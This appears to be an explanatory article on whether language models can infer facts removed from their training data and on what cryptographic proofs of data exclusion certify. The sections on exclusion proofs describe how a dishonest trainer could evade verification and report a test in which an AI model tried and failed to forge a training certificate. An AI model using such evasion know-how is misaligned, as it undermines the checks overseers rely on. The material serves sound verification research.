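# Inferring facts that were excluded from a language model's training data

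## Stated facts, implied facts and out-of-context reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It learns to do this from its training data, a very large collection of documents. Developers sometimes exclude particular content from this data, for instance because it could help someone build a weapon or would reveal the answers to a test they plan to run on the model. Even if they delete every passage that states a fact, the model may still be able to work it out from the remaining data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who removes all mentions of a hazardous piece of biology but leaves in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols that contain hints of it.

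An excluded fact is one whose explicit statements the developer has kept out of the training data. The remaining data are all the data the model trained on. The developer can sometimes also offer an exclusion proof, which is checkable evidence that no training record matched a given text or test. This proof covers only the training records, so the model may still be able to produce the fact, depending on what the remaining data imply and on how models acquire and use information.

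### Training, prompts and written reasoning

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that it calculates with. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer runs the model over books, web pages, papers and code, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Finetuning is a later, much smaller round of adjustment on documents chosen for some purpose. Researchers who study inferred facts mostly use finetuning because it costs far less than pretraining and lets them write every added document themselves.

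In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, and the model runs one forward pass, a single calculation through its layers, for each token of its reply. The prompt and the reply so far make up the context window. Any information the model uses that is not in that window has to come from the weights. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step joins the context window, so the model can build on it and a person with access to the output can read it.

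### Facts that no single document states

In an invented example, a developer wants to exclude the fact that a woman named Mira was born in 1989, and deletes every sentence that gives her birth year from the training data. A remaining magazine profile mentions that Mira turned 30 in the year the Rivna bridge opened, and an article about regional transport says the bridge opened in 2019. Neither document contains the number 1989, and the transport article doesn't mention Mira, but together they imply her birth year, because 2019 minus 30 is 1989.

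The two sentences about Mira and the bridge are supporting facts, which are facts in the remaining data from which someone can infer the excluded one. The inference also requires the rule that a person who turns 30 in some year was born 30 years earlier. This rule is in neither document, but a model can learn it from many unrelated texts that no developer trying to hide Mira's age would think to delete.

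A document states a fact if someone could learn the fact by reading that document alone. The wording doesn't matter, so a table row with "b. 1989" states Mira's birth year as well as a full sentence does. Several documents jointly imply a fact if none of them establishes it alone but together they establish it, or at least make it probable. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), a paper on repairing models' reasoning with logic programs, draws a similar distinction in written reasoning between stated steps, which restate something in the input, and inferred steps, which derive something new from earlier steps. The sentence "Mira turned 30 in 2019" is a borderline case, because a reader can get the excluded birth year from it with one subtraction. A human censor would probably delete it, but a program that searches for Mira's name near "1989" would leave it in.

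A model could infer 1989 from the supporting facts during training, so that its weights already link Mira to 1989. It could also store the two facts separately and combine them when someone asks, either in the forward pass or by writing out the subtraction before answering. Success by one of these routes is little evidence that the model can use the others, so researchers test them separately.

### Out-of-context reasoning

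Inference is usually called out-of-context reasoning when its steps are not written down. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by a researcher at Truthful AI and UC Berkeley, uses the term when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context window. Evans gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Swift was born in 1989, and Camilo José Cela won that year. If the model has to answer at once and names Cela without writing anything about 1989, Evans presumes that it combined the two facts in its forward pass. This is a two-hop question, which means that answering it requires linking two facts through something the question does not name, in this case the year.

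If the model instead writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989 before it names Cela, Evans counts this as in-context reasoning. He also counts non-deductive inferences from many scattered examples as out-of-context reasoning. For example, Treutlein and colleagues finetuned a model on distances from an unnamed city, and it identified the city as Paris.

Cases also differ in where the premises appear. In Evans's *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, the slides for a 2023 talk, the prompt in the in-context case contains "A implies B", "A" and the question whether B is true. In the out-of-context case, each premise is in a separate training document, the prompt contains only the question, and the model is not allowed to write any steps. This is harder for the model, which has to recall two facts that the question may barely hint at. It is also harder for an observer to follow,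 because no text shows the model combining the premises.

The term dates from 2023. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used the phrase "out-of-context learning". They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that one training document might link the string "xyz" to Cleopatra and other documents might contain questions about "xyz". A model could use the link in those other documents only if it had stored it in its weights. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, credited that work for the term and gave what Evans regards as the first definition of out-of-context reasoning: recalling facts learned in training and using them at test time, even though the facts are not directly related to the prompt. They worried that a model undergoing a safety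 test might draw on papers it had read about that test. In one experiment, the finetuning documents stated that a company named Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the model how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, and checked whether the reply was in German.

Later authors have not kept to one definition, and the differences affect what counts as a success:

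- *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises the 2023 idea as recalling specific training facts that are not held in context. Read literally, that covers plain recall of a stated fact, with no reasoning at all.
- Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, require the premises to be absent from the prompt. Their models see relations such as a < b and b < c only in training, and then have to judge whether a < c.
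- Evans's definition concerns only the reasoning steps. His further examples include a long multiplication and subtraction done with no written working, although every number in it stands in the prompt.

Excluded facts require a narrower definition of out-of-context reasoning than Evans's. In the Mira example, neither the reasoning steps nor the evidence from training can appear in the prompt or the output. If a user pastes both documents into the prompt, a correct answer is evidence that the model can do the arithmetic, but very little evidence of what information its weights retained from training.

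Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define out-of-context reasoning differently from the others, as deducing implications by associating concepts, even those with no causal link. By this definition, the same process yields both true and false conclusions. They finetuned five models on data about invented people, which gave a city for every person but a language for only a fifth of them. Each city was always paired with the same language, and the models were tested on the missing languages. They repeated the experiment with pairings that have no real-world basis, such as a person's sport and their taste in music.

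For the true pairings of city and language, the models almost always ranked the correct answer first among ten candidates (average rank between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 is the top). They ranked the correct answer lower for the made-up pairings, but the average rank was still below 2 in 17 of 20 combinations of model and pairing. A model that knew only which five candidates were of the right kind would average about 2, so the models had mostly learned the arbitrary associations too. Given that Raul lives in Paris, a model trained this way may infer that he speaks French and, just as readily, that he codes in Java. An inferred answer about an excluded fact therefore needs to be checked against what the remaining data support.

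### Four explanations for a correct answer

Suppose a model trained on the remaining data answers "1989" when asked for Mira's year of birth. It may have inferred the year from the profile and the transport article, but there are three other explanations, and each has misled researchers or could easily do so.

The model may be recalling a statement that the developer overlooked. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens. They pretrained models and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models could still finish up to about 40% of the sequences. This fell to about 1% when they deleted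 every passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

Liu and colleagues searched the data for the source of some randomly chosen survivors and found a near-duplicate for every one, with slight changes that kept the filter from detecting it. Under the strictest filter, more of the survivors were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They report no case of a model creatively reconstructing deleted text, though their largest model had only 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They tested for exact wording, and a model can have learned a fact without being able to reproduce any particular sentence about it. Still, the result gives some reason to suspect a leftover copy before concluding that the model inferred the fact. In Mira's case, the copy might be a photo caption with her name and "born '89".

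A model might also guess a fact correctly from frequencies. If the remaining data make Mira sound like a professional in mid-career, a model might choose among twenty plausible birth years and guess 1989 one time in twenty. Real questions are often far easier to guess. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) discusses a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "United States" without knowing her birth year, because her name and "United States" often appear together in ordinary text, or because "United States" is a common answer to questions that ask for a country. The researchers judged 85% of an earlier set of test questions open to such shortcuts.

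Finally, the prompt may have supplied the information. Berglund and colleagues describe a model that answers in German because its prompt tells it to. Its output looks exactly like that of a model that inferred from its training that it should answer in German. Less obvious cases occur in practice, such as when a question mentions Mira's age in passing or a search tool adds a web page with her date of birth to the context window. A correct answer would then provide no evidence about the model's training.

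Researchers often cannot tell which of these explanations is correct when the fact is about a real person. Evans acknowledges this, and calls his Taylor Swift example only "probably not memorized". The example has also become less useful since he published it, because his primer prints the question next to the answer, and a later model trained on a copy of the primer could recall the answer.

### Invented entities and baselines

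Experimenters avoid much of this by inventing the people and things they ask about. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, wrote hundreds of facts about fictional couples, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. No pretraining document can contain Russ's family history, and the experimenters wrote all the finetuning documents, so they know which facts those documents state and which they leave to inference. They could also put the marriage and the birthplace in separate documents, so that a model couldn't link Russ to Showing merely because the two names appear together. To keep the reasoning out of the output, they instructed the model to give only the answer.

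Even when names are invented, a model can guess correctly if there are few possible answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked their model about random strings that had not appeared in its training data, and it still got some answers right, since a question about someone's gender or occupation is in effect multiple choice. Experimenters therefore need a baseline, the score a model would get without making the inference.

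The simplest baseline is the same model before finetuning, which scored 2% in the chatbot experiments of Berglund and colleagues. Treutlein and colleagues found that this comparison can exaggerate the benefit of finetuning, because the original model often refuses to answer questions about unfamiliar things, and a refusal scores zero. They mostly used a stricter test. In one task, they finetuned a model on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions and asked it to define each one. A model may answer "x + 14" sometimes regardless of its training, so they also measured how often it gave that definition when asked about one of the other functions. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would answer "x + 14" one time in 19 in both cases. Only a model that had associated "x + 14" with the right function would give that answer more often for that function than for the others.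 Balesni and colleagues similarly compared the probability a model gave to correct answers with the probability it gave to answers shuffled among the questions.

Both comparisons test whether the answer depends on the evidence. For Mira, an experimenter could train a second model on data in which the bridge opened in 2016. If that model answers 1986 instead of 1989, its answer depends on the bridge document. If it still answers 1989, it is getting the year from somewhere else.

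With real facts, the best available substitute is to search for documents that would make inference unnecessary. Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, leaving 7,232 questions. Of these, 4,484 are about who won something in the year a person was born. Their printed example of this type, about the Nobel Prize in Literature, has the same form as Evans's question. They did not have the training data for most of the models they tested, so they could not guarantee that the two names never appeared together in it.

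Invented facts provide control, but a model may store them differently from facts about real people. Russ and Hay appear only in a short burst of finetuning on near-identical sentences, whereas real people appear in many kinds of text throughout pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up can produce spurious failures as well as prevent spurious successes. If a model beats a fair baseline on invented facts, that is strong evidence that it can infer, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it could not infer an excluded fact from its pretraining documents.

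## What a proof of data exclusion certifies

When a developer claims to have kept a passage out of a model's training data, outsiders usually have to take its word, because examining the finished model doesn't settle the matter. The standard method, membership inference, checks for signs that the model was trained on a text, such as unusually high probability assigned to each next word. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a positive result is not convincing evidence, because nobody knows how often the method raises a false alarm. Measuring that would require training copies of the model without the text, which is too expensive for a large model. A negative result is also weak evidence, since a model may have learned a fact without memorizing its wording.

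Better evidence has to come from the training run itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier that certain data produced a given set of weights. An exclusion proof also requires searching that data for the excluded text.

### Committing to data, weights and updates

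These protocols depend on hash functions. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and for a secure hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If a trainer publishes the hash of a dataset and later hands over the dataset, anyone can recompute the hash and detect a change of even one character.

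A hash published for this purpose is a simple commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says that a commitment should be binding, so that the trainer cannot later pass off different data as the original, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash of a short text is binding but hides the text poorly, because anyone can hash guesses and compare the results. Schemes that need secrecy therefore mix in a random number that the trainer keeps private.

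Before training, the trainer commits to the starting weights and the training program. The program then updates the weights many times, each time on one batch of text. For each update, the trainer writes a record containing commitments to the batch and to the weights before and after the update, along with the hash of the previous record. If the trainer later changes a record, its hash changes, so every later record has to change too. The verifier checks that each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, and that the released model's weights appear in the chain of records.

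So far the verifier knows only that the trainer has settled on one complete history, which could be false. The trainer could have recorded a batch of cookery articles while training on something else. The verifier also needs evidence that the declared program, given the recorded batch and starting weights, produces the recorded ending weights. Someone can replay a sample of the updates and compare the results, or the trainer can supply a mathematical proof that every update is correct. Either procedure is sound if a trainer can get a false claim accepted only with a small probability that the designers can calculate.

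The trainer also has to make the commitments during training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a certificate that a model's owner can use to show that the same model could have been obtained from a dataset without a disputed record. The definition covers owners who did train on that record, so a log compiled after training may describe a possible history of the model rather than the real one.

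### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that answers exclusion queries by replaying a sample of updates. Saving the full weights at every update would be too slow, so the system saves a sketch of them, made by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. To alter the weights without changing the sketch, a trainer would have to alter more entries in any row they changed than there are random directions. Spot checks on individual weights are more likely to catch such widespread changes.

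The system hashes each whole batch of text to tie it to the chain. It also hashes every window of L consecutive tokens in the batch, where L is fixed in advance. To check whether a passage was in the training data, the verifier hashes the passage in windows of L tokens and looks for those hashes in the chain. If a hash is missing, the recorded data did not contain that window. If it is present, the data almost certainly did, although two different windows can occasionally share one of these fast hashes and cause a false alarm.

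After each update, a hash of its record determines, effectively at random, whether the update is replayed. The record already includes the ending weights, so the trainer has committed to the result before learning whether it will be checked. A program on the trainer's own machines replays the selected updates. The verifier only has to check the resulting records, which takes far less computation than repeating the run.

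Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of updates in their main experiments. At that rate, their proven upper bound on the chance that k falsified updates all go undetected is at best 0.99^k, and it is weaker if the trainer finds changes that leave the sketch intact. A single falsified update would thus escape about 99% of the time, and a hundred would all escape about 37% of the time. The chance falls to 1% at about 460 falsified updates.

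Liu and Sharma mainly wanted to catch larger-scale tampering. They substituted, added and removed passages in the training sequences, and the system almost always detected the tampering at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, meaning to implant unwanted behaviour through its training data. They also used an optimiser to search for changes that would alter the outputs of a 100-million-weight model but not its sketch, and the system detected every attempt they report.

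The largest model in the experiments had 2.02 billion weights. On two processors, training it with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training it without the system. The largest commercial models are many times bigger, so the low overhead at this size is only indirect evidence about them.

Exclusion queries also require developers to disclose a lot. Liu and Sharma promise protection against false claims of exclusion only in the setting they call open training, where the verifier has both the model and its training data. They are not entirely consistent, because their overview of the settings also marks the absence of test data as checkable when a developer releases only the weights. If open training is necessary, the method is little use for models whose developers treat their data as a trade secret.

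### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to training, so that a party can prove it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

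To construct such a proof, the trainer rewrites the training computation as a very large set of equations in whole-number arithmetic. A matrix multiplication, for example, becomes a long list of multiplications and additions. For functions that don't reduce easily to those operations, the trainer proves that each input and output appears together in a table of permitted pairs. Random challenges then test all the equations at once, and a trainer who used a wrong value anywhere will almost certainly fail. Sampled replay, by contrast, can miss a single falsified update. In the system described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a trainer who swaps in even one sample that the declared data policy forbids has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

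The trainer can search a secret dataset in a similar way. Balan and colleagues explain that a trainer can privately compute any function of the committed data and publish the answer with a proof that it is correct. For an exclusion proof, the function would count the records that match the excluded text, and the published answer would be zero. They cite one system, ZKAUDIT, in which a copyright audit cost $108, but they describe proofs of training as feasible so far only for limited models.

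The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) could prove an update in under a second, but for a network of only about 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares later systems, including VeriLoRA, which proves steps of low-rank finetuning. This kind of finetuning saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Proving a step with VeriLoRA takes roughly a thousand times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving a month of training would take about 83 years on the same hardware, though the developer could shorten this by spreading the work over many more machines.

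Xia and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to arithmetic, because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proofs use numbers about 256 bits wide. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one finetuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, and it fits on one processor only because it handles the layers one at a time.

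*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by leaving the training run out of the proof. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then chooses some test passages, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. The work required doesn't depend on how long the model trained. Although the name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training, the method proves nothing about which data the trainer used, so it cannot certify exclusion. The auditor could choose a statement of the excluded fact as the test passage and check how much probability the model assigns to it. That would be membership inference with a guarantee that the trainer reported the score honestly.

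| Work | What the verifier can check | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | A record of every update, with 1% replayed | 2.02 billion weights | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long |
| Sun and colleagues | Every update | About 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update |
| VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues | Finetuning steps that train a small add-on | 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
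| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds at the largest size, for the operations covered |

The researchers used different hardware and security settings, so the overheads are only roughly comparable. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute the view that such proofs are impractical for the largest models. Liu and Sharma describe their proposal as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware, so they have argued, but not yet demonstrated, that the proofs could be made practical.

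### The certified statement

Let D be the committed training data, x the excluded text, and match(d, x) a test that is true when record d contains x in some specified sense. An exclusion proof certifies that

**there is no d in D such that match(d, x) is true.**

The strength of this statement depends on the test. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a protocol for deleting people's records from a model on request, in which the server proves that it has not added a deleted record back. The protocol compares hashes of whole records, so a record with one altered character would count as new. The test in *Training Witnesses* is broader because it finds a matching run of L tokens inside any longer document.

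In the Mira example, x might be "Mira was born in 1989". Neither of the two remaining documents contains that sentence. They would also pass a much broader test, such as one that flags every record containing both "Mira" and "1989", because neither contains the year. The certified statement is therefore true, even though the two documents together imply the fact. The test misses this implication because it examines each record separately.

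### From exclusion to ignorance

To get from the certified statement to the conclusion that a model does not know a fact, a developer needs further premises:

- (1) The proof is sound and covers the starting weights.
- (2) The test catches every statement of the fact.

The developer also needs either

- (3) The remaining data, with anything supplied when someone uses the model, do not determine the fact;

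or both of the following:

- (4) The model does not infer the fact during training or when answering directly.
- (5) The model cannot derive the fact through written reasoning.

If (1) and (2) are true, the model never trained on a statement of the fact, so it cannot be recalling one. It could still infer the fact, unless the evidence is insufficient (premise 3) or the model fails to use it (premises 4 and 5). Even then, it could guess the fact by luck.

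**Premise (1)** fails if the starting weights already contain the fact. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes how a developer could cause this by training first on a private dataset and then on the declared one. Even a flawless record of the second stage would not show anything about the earlier training.

Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier holds the complete initial training state, and that a trainer can therefore hide only a limited amount of information in it. They make no formal claim about what that state contains, partly to support finetuning of already trained models. This is a serious gap for an excluded fact, because nobody can reliably tell by inspecting billions of weights whether they encode Mira's year of birth. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* starts its proof from a public model, so everyone can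 agree on the starting weights, but that model may have learned the fact in its own pretraining.

The gap closes if training starts from random weights. Choi and colleagues describe a way for the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the starting weights and confirm that they had not already been trained. If the developer trains in several stages, each stage needs its own proof and has to start from the final weights of the previous stage.

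Sampled replay has a different weakness, because the limit of 0.99^k depends on the number of falsified updates, not the number of forbidden documents. A trainer could train for days on undeclared text and then insert the resulting weights as the outcome of a single update. The proved limit would allow this to escape detection about 99% of the time. Replaying every update would remove the weakness but require at least as much computing as the training itself. A zero-knowledge proof of every update would also remove it, with the overhead described above.

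Excluded data could also be hidden in the training program. Liu and Sharma point out that a program with the whole training set written into it would need no declared data, so they measure the program's size. A size limit can keep out a large corpus, but one sentence about Mira would fit in almost any program. The verifier would have to read the program to rule this out, but the protocol can run without disclosing the program.

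The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system also relies on a sealed program that runs on the trainer's machines and signs the records. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour. They tested this by giving the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to produce a false certificate. The model failed, but they did not commission a full professional audit.

These weaknesses matter more if the developer might be dishonest than if it might only be careless. A developer who overlooks a document has no reason to falsify updates, so the document will be in the chain, and a search with a suitable test will find it. Premise (1) is therefore well supported against honest mistakes, as long as training starts from random weights and the chain covers every stage. Ruling out deliberate concealment of one fact would take something close to a complete zero-knowledge proof, which no work in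 the table supplies for the full training of a large language model.

**Premise (2)** is harder to establish, because a fact can be stated in unlimited ways. The test in *Training Witnesses* looks for exact runs of tokens, so a search for "Mira was born in 1989" misses both "Mira, whose birth year was 1989" and the French "Mira est née en 1989". The verifier can search for many wordings and languages, but can't list them all. This matters in practice, since near-duplicates survived exact-match deletion in experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues.

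A language model could instead judge whether each record states the fact in any form. This would catch many more statements, but the model would also make errors. If 10,000 records state a fact and the model recognises 99% of them, 100 remain. If the data are secret, the judgements also need proofs. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes about 0.39 seconds per token to prove the output of a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take one processor more than 12,000 years. A developer would have to narrow the search first with a filter that needs less compute, and the premise would then depend on that filter too.

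The test must also examine the text the model trained on. Developers clean, reformat and sometimes rewrite raw documents before training, so a search of the raw documents could miss a statement that a rewriting program introduced. Balan and colleagues note that current systems do not make this processing fully verifiable. Hazardous facts are also harder to search for, because whoever runs the search needs to know what to look for, and a thorough list of forbidden statements is itself hazardous.

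Reading a random sample of the remaining records can miss many statements of the fact. If a reviewer reads 3,000 records and finds none that state it, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 does. In a dataset of a billion records, nearly a million could still state it.

Premise (2) is easier to establish for a narrow fact about someone who is rarely mentioned. If only 40 records name Mira, a person can read all of them, in any language, and check for her year of birth. Even this would miss a record that identifies her only by description, such as "the engineer who designed" a particular bridge. When a fact appears under many names and in many technical vocabularies, as hazardous scientific knowledge often does, premise (2) remains an estimate, however rigorous the accompanying proof.

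## When the remaining data still determine the excluded fact

Suppose a developer has established premises (1) and (2), so that no training record states Mira's year of birth. Premise (3) concerns whether the remaining records together determine that year. The answer depends on the records, not on how strong the model trained on them is.

One way to tell whether the remaining data determine Mira's birth year is to check whether she was born in 1989 in every possible situation consistent with those data. If she was, the data entail the fact. The magazine profile and the transport article entail it, as long as both are accurate.

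Now suppose nobody recorded when the bridge opened, but a school newsletter lists Mira among the pupils who left in 2007. Most pupils leave in the year they turn 18, so the best guess for her birth year is 1989. The data make this year probable but not certain, because she may have skipped or repeated a year. If the only record about Mira mentions that she is an engineer, the data leave her birth year open, because they don't favour any one year much over its neighbours.

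The difference between a probable fact and an open one is a matter of degree, so the developer has to decide where to draw the line. A one-in-five chance of guessing someone's birth year may be harmless, but data that narrow an ingredient in a hazardous recipe from a thousand candidates to five could be nearly as bad as naming it, because someone could try all five.

### Entailment and deductive closure

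*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of entailment that a program can check. The paper is about unlearning, which means removing a fact from a model that has already learned it, but the definition applies equally to training data. It starts from a set of facts and a set of rules for deriving new facts from old ones. A program applies every rule to the facts it has, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. The resulting set is called the deductive closure of the original facts. The remaining data entail an excluded fact if their closure contains that fact.

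In Wu and colleagues' example, the excluded fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The remaining data include the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. One of the rules is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. The program recovers the excluded fact by applying this rule once.

The answer is reliable only if the rules are correct and complete. Wu and colleagues wrote 48 rules for a set of invented families, where they can treat this rule as exact. In a real family, Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so the same two facts would only make it probable that Camila is his mother. A missing rule causes the opposite error. If nobody includes the rule that turns Mira's age into a year of birth, 1989 will not be in the closure of the two documents, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the year cannot be inferred from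 them.

Entailment can also depend on exactly which supporting facts remain. Imagine that a developer deletes a city's name and position but leaves its exact distances from other places, on an Earth that is a perfect sphere of radius *r*. Let *p* be the arrow of length 1 pointing from the Earth's centre towards the city, and *a* the same kind of arrow towards a reference place. If the distance between them along the surface is *d*, then

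*p* · *a* = cos(*d*/*r*),

where the left side is the sum of the products of the two arrows' coordinates. Each distance therefore gives one linear equation in the three unknown coordinates of *p*. Three distances give three equations, which have a single solution unless the three reference places lie on one great circle, a circle such as the equator that divides the globe into equal halves.

Two distances usually leave two candidates, which are mirror images across the great circle through the two reference places. If both places are on the equator, each is equally far from the point at 49° north, 2° east and the point at 49° south, 2° east. The distance to a third place on the equator would not help, because that place is also equally far from both points, but the distance to the North Pole would distinguish them.

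A little background knowledge would also identify the right point. The northern point is close to Paris and the southern one is in the open ocean, so anyone who knows that the answer is a city needs only two distances. The unnamed city of Treutlein and colleagues was a puzzle of this kind. A developer who finds only two distances in the data could easily miss that they are enough to identify the city.

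### Inference control in databases

Database researchers were working on the same problem by the 1970s. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as their total salary, but is supposed to keep each person's record private. If it gives the total for ten people and then the total for nine of them, subtraction reveals the tenth person's salary. Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, use the term "inference problem" for the problem of preventing such indirect disclosures.

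A database can still reveal one person's salary even if it refuses questions about very small groups and groups that include almost everyone. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gives the example of a fictional college with 12 employees, of whom only one, Dodd, is a female professor of computer science. All 12 salaries total $194,000 and the other 11 total $179,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. A database that answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people would refuse to give either total. But it would give the total for the five women, which is $90,000, and the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. Subtracting the second from the first again gives Dodd's salary of $15,000.

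Denning and colleagues called the description that picks out those four women a tracker. They also found a more general tracker that works without prior knowledge of the people in the database, and showed that almost all databases have one. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect individual records.

Denning and Schlorer divided defences for databases into two kinds: adding noise to the answers, and withholding harmless statistics along with the sensitive ones. A developer who deletes supporting facts as well as the excluded fact is using the second defence, and choosing which supporting facts to delete is itself difficult.

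To prove that a secret is safe, someone has to show that at least one other set of records, with a different value for the secret, would have produced the same published statistics. This problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Inferring Secret Information in Relational Databases* reports a similar result for databases of linked tables, such as one matching accounts to balances and another matching accounts to customers.

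The 2010 United States census is a real example. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from it, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) treated each published count as an equation about the unknown individual records and used a computer to search for records that satisfied all the equations. For some blocks, this can be done by hand. One table showed that the only resident of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, was white, a second showed a man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed someone who was not Hispanic. Combined, they show that the resident was a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29, a description that none of the tables contains.

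In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to earlier claims from the Bureau's researchers, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables. He argued that claims to have identified people from a reconstruction are highly suspect without proof that the reconstruction is unique. He was right to ask for that proof, since the tables entail a fact only if no alternative fits them.

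For every inhabited census block, Abowd and colleagues calculated the largest share of records that could differ between any two reconstructions matching the census tables. The share was zero in 70% of these blocks, home to 97 million people, which proves that each of them has only one possible reconstruction. For the country as a whole, the share was at most 20.1%. Their calculation shows that a problem that is intractable in general can still be manageable when it splits into small pieces.

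The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a different reconstruction. Abowd and colleagues grouped most adult ages into bands such as 25 to 29, so the exact age within a band can still vary. But in those 70% of blocks, their result refutes the claim of endless alternatives for sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

They also found that without two of the 34 groups of tables they used, both about race, the tables would have determined the records of 14.3 million fewer people, or about 83 million instead of 97 million. Adding ordinary-looking data that describes no individual can thus make the data entail a fact they had previously left open.

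The tables entail the contents of a file, though, and the Bureau had altered that file by swapping some households' records between places. The tables can therefore only make a resident's true answers probable. Abowd and colleagues looked at the 3.4 million people in the exactly reconstructed blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. An attacker who already had accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity these people had actually reported.

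### How weak evidence accumulates

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the probability of a fact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis H is true divided by the probability that it is false. After seeing evidence E, the new odds are

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares the probability of the evidence if H is true with its probability if H is false.

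Suppose a developer deletes every statement that a certain coin lands heads 70% of the time, but leaves in many records of single flips. A reader knows that the chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.8 and starts with even odds. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and a tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. A single record can shift the odds to 3 to 2 at most, so a reviewer who read the records one at a time would have little reason to delete any of them.

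To see what many flips do, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. A head contributes ln 0.875, or −0.134, and a tail contributes ln 1.5, or 0.405. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If the coin really is the 0.7 coin, the average contribution of a flip is

0.7 × (−0.134) + 0.3 × 0.405 ≈ 0.028 nats.

Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The expected evidence reaches that level after about 78 flips.

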